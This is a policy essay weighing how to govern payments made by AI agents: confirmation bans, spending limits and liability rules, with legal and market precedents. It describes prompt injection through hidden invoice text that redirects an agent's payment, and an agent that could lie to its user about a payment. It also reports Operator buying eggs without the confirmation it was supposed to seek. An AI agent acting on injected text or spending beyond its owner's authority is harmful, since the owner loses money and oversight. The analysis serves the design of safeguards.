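Some of the best objections to requiring confirmation come from people who favour human control. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a system that is usually right "is more likely to be inappropriately trusted when wrong". An owner who has approved 200 correct invoices may barely look at the next one. CoinFello's *Why Crypto AI Agents Need a Pause Button* says that a screen showing only a wallet address and a dollar figure isn't meaningful oversight, because most users can't interpret a raw transaction but click anyway. If that is right, a law that required showing users only the amount and payee would often produce approvals without meaningful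 oversight.

Who controls the screen also matters. MetaMask's *Agent Wallet*, the documentation for a crypto wallet, gives several examples in which the agent confirms the details with the user and then executes the transaction, subject to automatic safety checks. An agent taken over by an attacker could describe the payment falsely. Ledger instead shows the details on the screen of a separate device, where the user must physically approve them. Ledger (2026) explains that a compromised agent can request a signature but can't produce one. Ledger benefits from this argument because it sells the devices, but the argument applies to any screen that the agent can't alter.

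#### Consent to a payment should mean consent to that payment

Letting agents sign without confirmation raises a problem of consent even if they never make mistakes. A person who said months ago that her agent could pay "routine invoices" hasn't agreed to a specific invoice that didn't exist then. Ledger's *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) frames the issue as "who authorized this exact action?" Knowing which agent sent a payment doesn't answer this, because someone other than the agent's owner may have instructed it.

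British consumer law gives the objection some support. Retailers must make sure consumers understand key information, such as cancellation rights, at the point of purchase. The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks sending this information to an agent is probably not enough, and that regulators may require "the consumer's actual awareness". But this duty concerns the terms of a sale, which a shopper could know without approving each payment. Requiring approval also would not ensure that the shopper had read them.

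People also often give general consent, as when an employer lets an office manager buy supplies. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* describes degrees of delegation, starting with an explicit "yes" for every action and then automating low-risk tasks. Ledger also accepts that a person can authorise an action through "a policy that human approved". The premise is therefore strongest against vague permissions. A permission to pay five named suppliers at known accounts, up to £1,000 each, leaves far fewer details that the owner didn't agree to.

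#### A click costs little beside the loss

CoinFello argues that the hard part of using crypto services is working out what to do. Once an agent has done that, the company says, "One confirmation step is not the friction." There is some support for this in Alipay's AI Pay service, which asked users to confirm and, by Alipay's count, processed more than 120 million transactions in one week of February 2026.

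A rough calculation suggests that the premise holds for large payments but not for very small ones. If checking a payment takes ten seconds and the owner values her time at £20 an hour, each check costs about 5.6p. For £840 invoices, checking pays for itself if it prevents one complete loss in about 15,000 payments. For a program that buys data at 1p a request, the check costs more than five times as much as the payment. Such small payments are a large part of what some developers envisage. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents on blockchains, describes them as "high-frequency, low-value interactions".

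The delay caused by requiring confirmation can be a bigger burden than the click itself. An agent may find a cheap flight at 3 a.m. and lose it while its owner sleeps. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons says the aim of agentic payments is to minimise human input, which a prompt for every small action would defeat. Many people may not mind the prompts. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent shop and pay. Those who are unwilling can protect themselves by keeping confirmation on, so a ban would mainly restrict the minority who would rather turn it off.

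### Six different bans

People can accept some of these premises and reject others, and so support quite different laws. A ban on every unconfirmed payment depends on nearly all of them, including the claim that confirming a 1p payment is worth a click, while narrower bans depend on fewer.

| What the law would forbid without confirmation | What its supporters have to show | Would the owner have to approve the £840 transfer? |
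|---|---|---|
| Every payment by an agent | People catch errors, and a click is worth its cost at any amount; or consent must always be specific | Yes |
| Payments that nobody can reverse | Finality makes errors much worse, and people catch some of them | Yes, if the law treats fast bank transfers as irreversible |
| Payments above a set sum | Large errors happen, and people catch some of them | Only if the threshold is below £840 |
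| Payments to new payees | People can recognise a wrong payee | Yes, if new bank details count as a new payee |
| Payments by consumers | Consumers need more protection than firms do, as well as the premises for confirmation itself | No |
| Letting the model hold the signing key | Models err unpredictably, and a key gives them too much power | No |

The ban on irreversible payments without human confirmation would heavily affect very small payments between machines, where confirmation is hardest to justify, because developers are building many of those payments on blockchains. This is a drawback of what otherwise looks like a sensible compromise.

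Thresholds avoid that problem, but the law would need to count payments together, or an agent could split £5,000 into ten payments of £500. Buterin's $100 threshold is a daily total for this or a similar reason. He would also limit the number of transactions, partly because an attacker could use transactions to leak private data.

A new-payee rule more directly targets invented and injected account numbers. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, includes a "first-payment review" among eight checks, along with spending limits and lists of approved addresses. A payment that fails any check goes to the user's own device for approval. The protocol is meant to keep agents "economically capable but never economically sovereign", yet payments that pass all eight checks go ahead without confirmation. A new-payee rule would not stop an agent from paying a familiar supplier twice.

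A ban that covers only consumers would fit laws that already give them more protection. But consumers often have better refund rights than businesses, so the argument that losses can't be reversed is weaker for them. The ban also wouldn't protect small firms, which may be no better than households at spotting fraudulent invoices.

A different kind of rule keeps the key away from the model but doesn't require a person to approve anything. Alqithami recommends that an agent never hold a long-lived private key and instead send requests to a separate signing service, which checks payees, amounts and the rate of payments and can sign automatically. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) also finds that a key with unilateral control over funds suits agents poorly, and recommends human approval thresholds as one control among several. The case for separating the key from the model is the easiest to defend,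 since the rule works even if people are bad at checking payments. But it also allows fully automated signing, so on its own it wouldn't achieve what supporters of a ban want.

### A definition that catches too much

A workable ban has to be narrower than a ban on all fully automated signing, which would also cover standing orders for rent, direct debits, card subscriptions and the programs that trade shares thousands of times a day. Those arrangements have their own controls, and banning them would cause far more trouble than AI agents have so far.

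A ban could cover only payments in which a large language model takes part. That would exempt standing orders, but it would be easy to avoid. The small firm could ask a model to write an ordinary program that reads invoices and pays them. No model would be running when the £840 went out, so the payment would be legal, even if the model had put a mistake in the program. It is also unclear how much a model would have to do to "take part", since it might choose the payee or only sort the inbox before a conventional program takes over.

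The ban could instead cover software that chooses a payee, amount or date that no person fixed beforehand. A standing order would be exempt because the payer has fixed all three. An agent that picks a florist and spends up to 200 yuan would be covered. But a trading program also chooses what to buy, when and at what price, so it would need an exemption, perhaps for regulated firms. The rule would also need careful drafting for direct debits, since the amount can vary and the payee's software usually calculates it.

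The law could instead require confirmation depending on where the payment details came from. An agent could pay an account the owner had entered in her supplier list, but would need her approval to use an account number it had read in an email. This definition fits the danger in the invoice case much better. It also turns the ban into something close to delegation within fixed limits, because the owner would no longer approve each payment.

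A ban would also have to define confirmation. European rules already let a payer approve a batch of payments with a single code. If the ban allowed a business owner to approve 300 invoices at once, she could comply while looking at almost none of them. If she had to approve each payment separately, ordinary payroll might become impractical when software prepared the payments. The law would also have to specify who may confirm. Otherwise an agent provider could hire staff to click "approve" on behalf of customers they had never met.

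### A ban that reaches banks better than private keys

A legislature can require banks, card issuers and wallet companies to refuse an agent's payment until the customer confirms it. These firms could lose their licences if they disobeyed, and many already send approval prompts. But an agent that controls the customer's computer might be able to approve the prompt itself, so an effective rule would probably need to require a separate device or a biometric check.

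Banks would also need to recognise agent payments. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. If the bank can't tell an agent from a person using the same login, it has to ask everyone for confirmation or miss some agent payments.

A ban would be much harder to apply to software that people run themselves, because a crypto wallet needs no bank's approval. According to Basu, Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said in March 2026 that AI systems can't open bank accounts but can operate crypto wallets. Such a system also needs little outside help. Buterin, for example, runs a freely available model on his own laptop and wrote his own confirmation step for email and messages. Someone building a wallet agent could leave such a step out.

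A valid signature looks the same on the blockchain whether a person approved the transaction or a program signed it without confirmation. Investigators could sometimes find out from the owner's computer, but they would usually have no reason to look until money had been lost, and the person who lost it would often be the one who had broken the law.

Regulators could also restrict the companies that sell agents with signing built in, or the exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money. They could act against developers who publish tools for autonomous signing, although copies of open-source code would stay in circulation. These measures would make unconfirmed signing less convenient for ordinary users but would not stop determined users.

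A ban that bound only licensed firms might push some payments from cards to private wallets, where mistakes are permanent. Armstrong's company would gain from such a shift, so his forecast that agents may soon make more transactions than people should be treated with some caution. The small firm could hardly switch anyway, because its suppliers want pounds in a bank account. For firms like it, a rule requiring banks to get human confirmation before paying new payees could work without covering private wallets. A ban on irreversible payments would have to cover those wallets, where the argument about irreversibility is strongest but the law is hardest to enforce.

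## The case for letting agents sign within fixed limits

The principal sets in advance the amounts, payees and dates she will accept, and the agent can then sign any payment within those limits without asking her. The bank, card issuer or wallet refuses any other payment or sends it to her for approval.

The payment system has to refuse payments over the limit. If the small firm's owner only tells the model not to spend more than £1,000, the model may misread her instruction, or a fraudster's hidden text may override it. Her existing limit of £1,000 per invoice is weak because it doesn't restrict payees or monthly totals.

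### Who supports it, and what they want from it

Card networks and payment firms are building products that let agents pay within fixed limits. Several card networks now issue single-purpose tokens for agents, with spending and usage controls that the customer can set, according to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026). Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* advertises a similar service to wallet companies. The user links an agent to her wallet once, sets her preferences and authenticates, and later payments go through without "manual confirmation for every small transaction".

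These firms generally earn money when payments go through, and Alipay+ tells wallet companies that frequent small payments between agents will create new ways to make money. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how high the firms set the default limits, though it doesn't make limits a bad idea.

Payment firms want limits so that agents can pay more freely, but Peter Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, wants them so that someone can stop the agents. He worries that capable AI systems may be hard to shut down. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank's staff blog that gives his own views, he treats access to money as something authorities can grant and take back. He suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping their value or volume, restricting what they can pay for, and escalating unusual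 activity. Authorities could also prepare powers to cut agents off in dangerous situations. People's own accounts would stay as they are.

Hui Gong of University College London proposes "bounded autonomy" in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*. Gong would put spending caps, approved payees and time windows as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still hold if the software directing the agent misbehaves. For questions of judgement, such as whether a permitted payee is suitable, Gong recommends other controls, including anomaly thresholds, signed logs and escalation to a person. *SoK* recommends tying each permission to a particular task and avoiding standing authority over a whole wallet.

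### What limits offer

The most obvious argument is that an agent loses much of its value if someone has to approve everything it does. Gong gives the example of an agent that monitors the collateral behind a loan. When the collateral's price starts to swing, the agent requests a live price feed from an approved provider, checks that the fee is below its cap, pays, and attaches the receipt to a risk report. If it had to wait for a manager to approve the fee, the prices could be stale by the time they arrived. Gong also thinks giving the agent an unrestricted company card would be unacceptable.

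British figures suggest that some customers like skipping the approval step. Variable recurring payments, which go out under a permission given in advance, made up 8% of open banking payments in 2024 data cited in UK Finance's *Open Banking Payments Commercial Model* (2025). The other 92% were one-off payments, which the customer authenticates each time. By mid-2026 the recurring share was about 16%, according to FCA figures in Mondaq's *UK Payments Initiative Launches New Open Banking Recurring Payments Scheme*. But most of these recurring payments probably moved money between a customer's own accounts, where the risk is low.

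A better argument, for payments, is that a hard cap limits the loss even if nobody knows why the agent failed. Suppose the owner adds a cap of £4,000 per calendar month and checks her bank statement at the end of each month. The agent might invent account numbers, misread her instructions or obey a fraudster, but it can't lose more than £4,000 before she looks. If she skips a month, the maximum is £8,000. With only her current limit of £1,000 per invoice, the agent could keep paying false invoices until the account was empty.

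*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test of this idea. An operator asked a customer-support agent for an immediate $1,200 refund, although the agent's role allowed at most $500 per refund. The correct response was to refund nothing and pass the request to someone more senior. The agent did so in 48 of 60 runs, and no refund above $500 went through in any run.

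The 60 out of 60 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper reports only one attempt to exceed the limit, which the software blocked. The test is more useful for showing how a limit differs from good judgement, since an agent that paid out $500 would have failed the test without exceeding its limit.

A cap also has to apply before the money is committed. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets for model usage, notes that a wallet limit can't prevent overspending within a request already in progress. The cost of using a model is known only afterwards, so the software has to reserve a cautious estimate first. An invoice's price is known before anyone signs, but an agent buying metered data could have the same problem.

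Supporters can also argue that a few careful decisions are better than many hurried ones. If the owner checks 500 invoices a year for ten seconds each, the checks take about 83 minutes in total, but no single check is long enough to phone a supplier. She could instead use that time to call her regular suppliers and confirm their account numbers, which are what the fraudster in the invoice case changes. This assumes that she would make the calls and that her suppliers rarely change banks.

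### Payments people already leave to software

The existing arrangements for paying or trading without human confirmation differ in how much they leave open.

| Arrangement | Fixed in advance | Left open | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Payee, amount and dates | Nothing | The bank corrects its own mistakes; if the payer entered the wrong account, the bank only has to try to recover the money |
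| British direct debit | Payee | Amount and date, with advance notice | The payer's bank owes an immediate refund |
| Variable recurring payment | Payee, maximum per payment and per period, any end date | Amount and timing within the limits | Refund of unauthorised payments; other protection varies |
| Automated trading in US shares | Credit or capital limits, and limits on price and size | What to trade, when, and at what price | An exchange may cancel clearly erroneous trades; otherwise the firm usually bears the loss |

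A standing order is a weak precedent for agents because the software has nothing to decide.

Direct debits restrict the amount much less. A British payer normally sets no maximum, so an energy company can collect £90 one month and £300 the next if it gives notice. People accept this largely because the Direct Debit Guarantee entitles them to a refund from their bank if the company or the bank makes a mistake. The most familiar example of paying without confirmation therefore relies on refunds and on control over who may collect, and hardly at all on spending limits.

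The refund can also be slower than the guarantee suggests. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6269304*, a customer complained about a direct debit that left his account on 20 January 2026. Triodos Bank had told him it needed more information before it could refund him. By the time of the decision, everyone seemed to agree that the payment shouldn't have been taken.

Variable recurring payments are the closest match for the authority supporters want agents to have. Under the British technical standard, Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments* (2026), the customer approves a named payee account and maximum amounts, and the bank must reject any payment outside those terms. The standard also treats the customer as having explicitly consented to each payment if the payee is fixed and the maximum amounts are clear. This partly answers the objection that nobody can consent to an invoice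 that doesn't exist yet, but only if the payee is known in advance.

The industry has started with payees it considers safe. The Paypers' *UK banks and fintechs launch Open Banking payment scheme* (2026) reports that a commercial scheme launched in June for payments to government bodies, utilities, charities and financial firms. UK Finance reported that the industry had proposed no extra purchase protection for this first group because the risk was low.

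UK Finance proposed two options for online shopping: customers could get protection similar to a debit card's, or their banks could protect purchases only if the merchant failed. Until the industry settles this, a customer's protection depends partly on which provider she pays through. At a minimum, she can ask her bank to refund a payment she did not authorise, according to RBS's *What protections do I have when making a VRP*. That may not help much if a wrong payment falls within limits she approved.

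### The market access rule

Automated share trading gives software far more freedom than any of these payments, and nobody approves each order. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automated limits that block bad orders before they reach it.

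The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* explains why speed matters. A program can place 1,000 orders a second. If a faulty one sends orders for 300 shares at $20 a share, and staff take two minutes to notice, it will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person can't approve orders at that rate, and checking them afterwards is too late.

The broker must set a total credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. Its systems must reject orders that would exceed those limits. They must also catch orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates.

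Several details of the rule would matter for agents too:

- Brokers have to count orders as they enter the market. One firm had suggested counting only completed trades, but by then the loss may have happened. An agent's pending payments should count towards its limit for the same reason.
- A broker can divide a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, but can't raise one share because another is unused. An agent that pays by card, bank transfer and crypto wallet has the same problem, since three separate limits of £4,000 add up to £12,000.
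- The broker must generally control the limits itself. The SEC had found that some brokers simply relied on their customers' assurances. A bank that trusted an agent provider to enforce the owner's limits would be in much the same position.

The rule shows that a regulator can accept large-scale automation without human confirmation if someone else enforces the limits. It gives that duty to professional firms, whose chief executives must certify the controls every year. A shop owner choosing settings in an app doesn't have the staff or expertise to enforce limits this way.

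### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident.

Knight's routing software split each customer order into smaller orders for different exchanges. In late July, staff installed new code for this on seven of eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on.

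The old function originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved that counter in 2005 and never retested the function. When orders carrying the reused switch reached the eighth server on 1 August, the function kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

The software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

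Knight's unmatched trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

Senior staff were also watching, and saw a large volume of positions building up when the market opened. But their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

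The Knight case is good evidence that automatic limits work better than human monitoring, but weaker evidence that they work better than human confirmation. Nobody asked Knight's staff to approve individual orders, and a person facing one clear question may do better than a person watching a crowded screen. The case is also a warning to supporters of limits, because the market access rule had applied to Knight for over a year and the firm's own compliance review had concluded that its controls met the requirements. Knight paid $12 million in what WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes as the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. A law requiring limits for agents would need a way to check that the limits block payments.

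### Losses that stay inside the limit

A cap limits the size of a loss but doesn't prevent one, so the £840 invoice is a difficult case for supporters of limits. A fraudster who knows that small firms often set their limits at £1,000 can send an invoice for £990.

Supporters can reply that the owner should also have restricted the agent to her suppliers' known accounts. This reply works well for invoices but less well for shopping, where the customer often wants the agent to find a seller she has never used.

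Denton's blog post describes how a *Washington Post* journalist found that Operator, an OpenAI agent, had spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking him to confirm. A $20 limit on the card would have stopped the purchase, though a $50 limit would not have. The case also counts against relying on confirmation alone, because the agent was responsible for asking and didn't, whereas a card limit applies whether or not the agent asks.

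Small errors can also add up even if none reaches the cap. At Knight, a limit on the size of each order might have caught nothing, since the damage came from the number of orders. Limits on the total and checks for duplicates deal with much of this problem. The British standard for variable recurring payments lets a bank apply several limits at once, such as monthly and yearly ones. It also requires the firm that starts the payments to notify the customer after each one.

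Even so, a total limit has to leave room for ordinary variation. If the small firm usually spends £3,000 a month on routine invoices and the owner sets a limit of £4,000, the agent could waste £1,000 every month, or £12,000 a year, without having a payment refused. Somebody still has to compare the payments with what the firm ordered, though doing this once a month is much less work than approving every invoice.

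### Limits that nobody thought about

The argument for setting limits in advance depends on people setting them carefully, and professionals often don't. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable limits for trading desks and customers, and firms that left certain types of order out of their checks. FINRA has also told firms to make sure that limits return to their old values after temporary increases. An owner who raises her agent's limit to buy a new oven could easily forget to lower it again.

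Consumers might not choose the limits themselves. Under the British standard, the firm that sets up a variable recurring payment can fill in the limits beforehand, as long as the customer can change them. A firm that doesn't want payments to fail has a reason to suggest high limits. In *cVRP*, Pirgon, who works for the payments company Modulr, gives the example of a permission for £500 a month for a year. The figure is only an illustration, but a customer who accepted it could be charged up to £6,000 over the year, even if her usual bill was £60.

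Better defaults would help with this. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system for controlling companies' spending on AI models. Its spending rules are on by default because "a cap someone forgot to enable silently does nothing". In one example, the system warns a user at 90% of her allowance and blocks her at 100%. A regulator could similarly require agent payments to start with low limits that expire after a few months. This would sometimes annoy users, and some would raise the limits without much thought, but they would at least have to act before taking on a larger risk.

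### A payer that does not follow fixed rules

Critics can also say that the precedents don't apply to agents, since a language model, unlike a direct debit system, doesn't follow fixed rules. Gong similarly contrasts software that executes set rules with an agent that interprets goals, revises plans and chooses whom to deal with. An agent can therefore fail in ways a standing order can't, for example when a web page manipulates it.

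This objection is weaker than it seems when it comes to the size of losses, because a limit on the total works whatever the software does. Knight's router followed fixed rules, yet its behaviour on 1 August still surprised the firm's staff. The market access rule requires brokers to block an order above the limit whether the cause is a bug, a typing error or a bad strategy.

The objection is stronger when applied to who receives the money. With standing orders, direct debits and variable recurring payments, the payer knows the payee in advance. A trading program may deal with strangers, but it trades through an exchange and gets shares the firm can resell. Knight limited its loss to $460 million on positions worth billions because it could unwind them. If an agent sends £840 to a fraudster, the firm gets nothing back.

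The precedents support letting an agent pay known suppliers at verified accounts, up to a monthly total. None of them lets software pick an unfamiliar recipient and send it money with nothing in return. For unfamiliar payees, supporters must either keep the limit small enough that the owner could afford to lose all of it or require her approval for those payments. Supporters who choose approval agree in practice with people who would ban unconfirmed payments to new payees. The two groups still disagree about whether the law should impose that rule or the owner should be free to turn it off.

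## The case for relying on liability, and who bears losses today

A third group would have the law require neither human confirmation nor a spending limit, and only settle who pays when an agent's payment goes wrong. Whoever pays would have a reason to prevent errors and could choose the cheapest way to handle them, whether that is human confirmation, a spending limit, a better model or no precaution.

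This position rarely appears in a pure form. *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, comes close. It calls on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, to update its payment rules because they give consumers no way to dispute an agent's errors. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, is more cautious. It says new law may be unnecessary and suggests private rules covering banks, merchants and AI developers. The banks' preference isn't surprising, since any new duty to refund customers would probably fall on them.

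### How liability could set the amount of confirmation

Suppose one invoice payment in 2,000 goes wrong and each error costs the full £840. The average loss is then 42p per invoice. If the owner's check costs 5.6p, as in the earlier calculation, and catches half the errors, it prevents an average loss of 21p per invoice, so she should check.

Suppose the agent provider can compare each account number with the supplier's past invoices for 1p, and that this catches nine errors in ten. The average loss falls to 4.2p. The owner's check would now save about 2p and still cost 5.6p, so someone who had to bear both costs would keep the software and stop asking the owner to confirm. A ban on unconfirmed payments would require the owner's confirmation in both cases.

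These figures are hypothetical, but the government wouldn't need to know the real ones. Only the party that bears the losses would need to know them, and it must also be able to act on them. Legal economists use the term "cheapest cost avoider", from Guido Calabresi's work on accident law, for the party that can avoid a loss for the least money. In this example, that party is the provider. If the law leaves the loss with the owner, she can click to confirm transactions or switch providers, but she can't install the check herself.

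In theory she could offer the provider 5p an invoice to add it, and then who was liable would hardly matter. But she probably doesn't know how often different agents make mistakes, and a provider with thousands of customers won't negotiate with one small firm.

### Spreading, reducing and settling losses

Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied this kind of reasoning to bank customers in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987). They wanted payment law to spread losses, reduce them and settle them cheaply.

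Spreading losses means placing them on the bank, because a bank with a million customers can recover £840 through slightly higher charges, while losing that sum could ruin a small firm's month. Reducing losses means placing them on whoever can prevent them at the lowest cost, including by inventing new precautions, and a customer who looks after her card still can't redesign the card system. Simple rules make losses cheaper to settle, because an inquiry into how careful each side was can easily cost more than the payment.

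A customer who never loses anything may become careless, so not all three aims support making the bank bear the loss. Cooter and Rubin proposed that the customer bear a small fixed sum and the bank bear the rest. American law does roughly this for stolen cards. Levitin (2011) defends those caps on customers' losses in *Private Disordering*. Levitin also wants competition authorities to challenge card networks' restrictions on merchants' prices, so that the cost of fraud affects which payment systems people use.

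An agent adds a party that the 1987 scheme didn't have, the agent's provider. The bank can still refund quickly and spread the cost, but it didn't choose the model and may not know what the owner asked for. The provider can improve the agent, and the owner decides how much authority to give it. The bank could refund the owner, less a small fixed sum, and then reclaim the money from the provider.

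The Payment Expert opinion column *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* argues that developers, banks, merchants and regulators should share responsibility. Losses would cost little to settle if each party's share were fixed, but basing shares on fault would bring back the inquiries that Cooter and Rubin wanted to avoid.

A bank that had to refund agents' errors might refuse to deal with agents. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, notes that American banks can already restrict or forbid agents' use of their payment credentials. Strict liability could therefore lead banks to impose something close to a ban. Supporters can reply that banks should turn away agents that keep paying the wrong people. This reply is much weaker if banks can't tell good agents from bad ones and turn them all away.

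### Defendants who can't pay and claims nobody brings

In the hidden-text case, the fraudster could have prevented the loss most easily but is also the person least likely to be found. Liability therefore has to fall on somebody else, who may not have the money to pay. If a flaw in one agent sends £840 from each of 1,000 firms to fraudsters, the total loss is £840,000, and a start-up with £100,000 could pay about 12p in the pound. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A company that can't pay for a disaster also has less reason to prevent one.

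Liability also works poorly when losses are too small to be worth claiming. A shopper who values her time at £20 an hour gains nothing by spending three hours to recover £60, even if she is certain to win. If 100,000 shoppers decide not to claim for this reason, the provider avoids £6 million of losses and has that much less reason to fix its agent. Rubin (1997), in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law*, argues that the enforcement mechanism of America's Uniform Commercial Code severely disadvantages consumers who seek the remedies the Code gives them. A bank's dispute process is far cheaper than going to court, which is a good reason to route refunds through banks even if someone else ultimately bears the loss.

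Proof may be the hardest problem. To show that the agent invented an account number, the owner may need to see what it read and produced, and the provider usually holds those logs. American consumer law addresses the same imbalance between customers and banks by requiring the bank to prove that the customer authorised a disputed transfer. The bank must also investigate promptly, without waiting for the customer to send documents, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. In a 2019 case, the regulator faulted an institution for rejecting claims only because the customers had dealt with the same merchant before. A similar rule would help people whose agents use one shop repeatedly. But these duties apply to financial institutions, and usually not to an agent provider that neither holds accounts nor issues the means of access to them.

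### Who pays today

Most current refund rules depend on whether the payer authorised the payment. The table gives the most likely answers for two versions of the invoice case. In one, the agent invents an account number that happens to belong to a stranger. In the other, it follows instructions in the fraudster's hidden text.

| Who pays, and how | Invented account number: who bears the loss? | Hidden text: who bears the loss? |
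|---|---|---|
| American consumer, electronic transfer | The consumer | Unsettled |
| American firm, bank transfer | The firm, with an exception for mismatched names | Usually the firm, with the same exception |
| British consumer or very small firm, bank transfer | The payer, though the bank must try to recover the money | Unsettled, with two possible refund routes |
| EU consumer or firm, bank transfer | The payer, if the bank checked the name | Unsettled |
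| Anyone, private crypto wallet | The payer | The payer |

### American consumers

Suppose an American's agent pays an $840 builder's bill from her personal account. Regulation E caps her loss if the transfer was unauthorised. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, someone who loses a card or login pays at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, and at most $500 if she tells it later. If she doesn't report unauthorised transfers within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing them, she may also have to bear later ones that a report would have prevented. Carelessness, such as writing her PIN on the card, doesn't raise these caps, and no contract can remove the protection.

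Who bears the loss therefore depends largely on whether a transfer counts as "unauthorised". The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* applies the term to a transfer that "a person other than the consumer" starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access. Under the official commentary, if a family member or co-worker with such access goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable unless she has already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. On this wording, telling only the AI agent's provider to stop would not end her liability.

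An AI agent doesn't fit the definition neatly, because a "person" must be a human being or an organisation. On one reading, the agent is the consumer's own tool, so she started the transfer herself. On another, the provider is the person, and she gave it access. Either way, she bears the loss if the agent invents an account number. She could claim that the transfer was "incorrect", which is a separate category of error, but the bank sent the money exactly where it was instructed to.

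Goodwin therefore has good grounds to call disputes between users and their banks "largely settled", at least for invented numbers. The Center for Data Innovation goes too far when it finds that users have no right to dispute agents' purchases, regardless of where the mistake occurred, since a bank that debits the wrong amount has still made an error it must correct. Dickinson Bradshaw, another law firm, worries in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that banks could instead unwittingly underwrite agents' mistakes. The text of the regulation gives banks a fairly strong defence when the agent simply gets something wrong.

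A payment triggered by hidden text is much harder to classify. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised when a hacker breaks into a consumer's phone and uses her mobile wallet. A consumer whose agent followed hidden text could argue that the fraudster hijacked her agent in the same way, and that she never gave him access to anything. The bank would answer that he only sent an email, and that the agent she had trusted made the payment.

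If a scammer persuades a person to send the money herself, American law generally treats the payment as authorised. Rust (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, notes that any relief for those victims is voluntary on the provider's part. For agents, the result may depend on whether a court thinks hidden text that misdirects an agent is more like breaking into a phone or lying to a helper. The Consumer Bankers Association lists compromised agents among the open questions. Because the burden of proof is on the bank, the consumer has a real chance of recovering the money.

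#### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, caps the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. It counts a use as authorised if the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may use the card. In *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, Gillette and Walt (2008) note that the rule for electronic transfers mentions only actual authority, a difference they find hard to explain. The difference matters less than it seems because the official commentaries to both rules hold customers liable when a helper they trusted exceeds the authority they gave.

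Apparent authority can also grow over time. Judge Rogers (2004), writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, held that an architecture firm had created apparent authority for its accounting manager's charges on a company card by repeatedly paying the bills without protest. An owner who pays her AI agent's card bill every month without reading it could create apparent authority in the same way.

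Fraud victims have a somewhat better argument with a credit card. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, unauthorised use includes a transaction by someone who used fraud either to obtain the card or to initiate the transaction in some other way. The second case could help victims of hidden text, whose sender never held the card. The $50 cap also protects business cardholders, although a business that gets ten or more cards for its employees can agree to more liability. A small American firm may therefore be safer letting its agent use a credit card than a bank transfer.

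If a consumer's agent buys goods that never arrive, the consumer can complain to the card issuer. Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the cost of such disputes in practice, including some from customers who just don't like what the agent chose.

### American firms

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same words, covers business transfers and consumer wire transfers. Under New York's version (New York State Senate, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, 2025), an order that passes the agreed security procedure can bind the firm "whether or not authorized" if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith. An order that an agent signs with a valid credential will usually pass the procedure, even if something went wrong before the agent signed.

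Under the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, a firm that did not authorise the order can return the loss to the bank only by proving that certain people did not cause the order, directly or indirectly. They include anyone the firm entrusted with its payments and anyone who got into its payment systems, whether or not the firm was at fault. In the hidden-text case, the bank would argue that the fraudster got into those systems through the inbox, and the firm would probably fail to prove otherwise. If the number was invented, the firm could argue that software isn't a "person", but the bank could reply that the firm had entrusted its payments to the provider.

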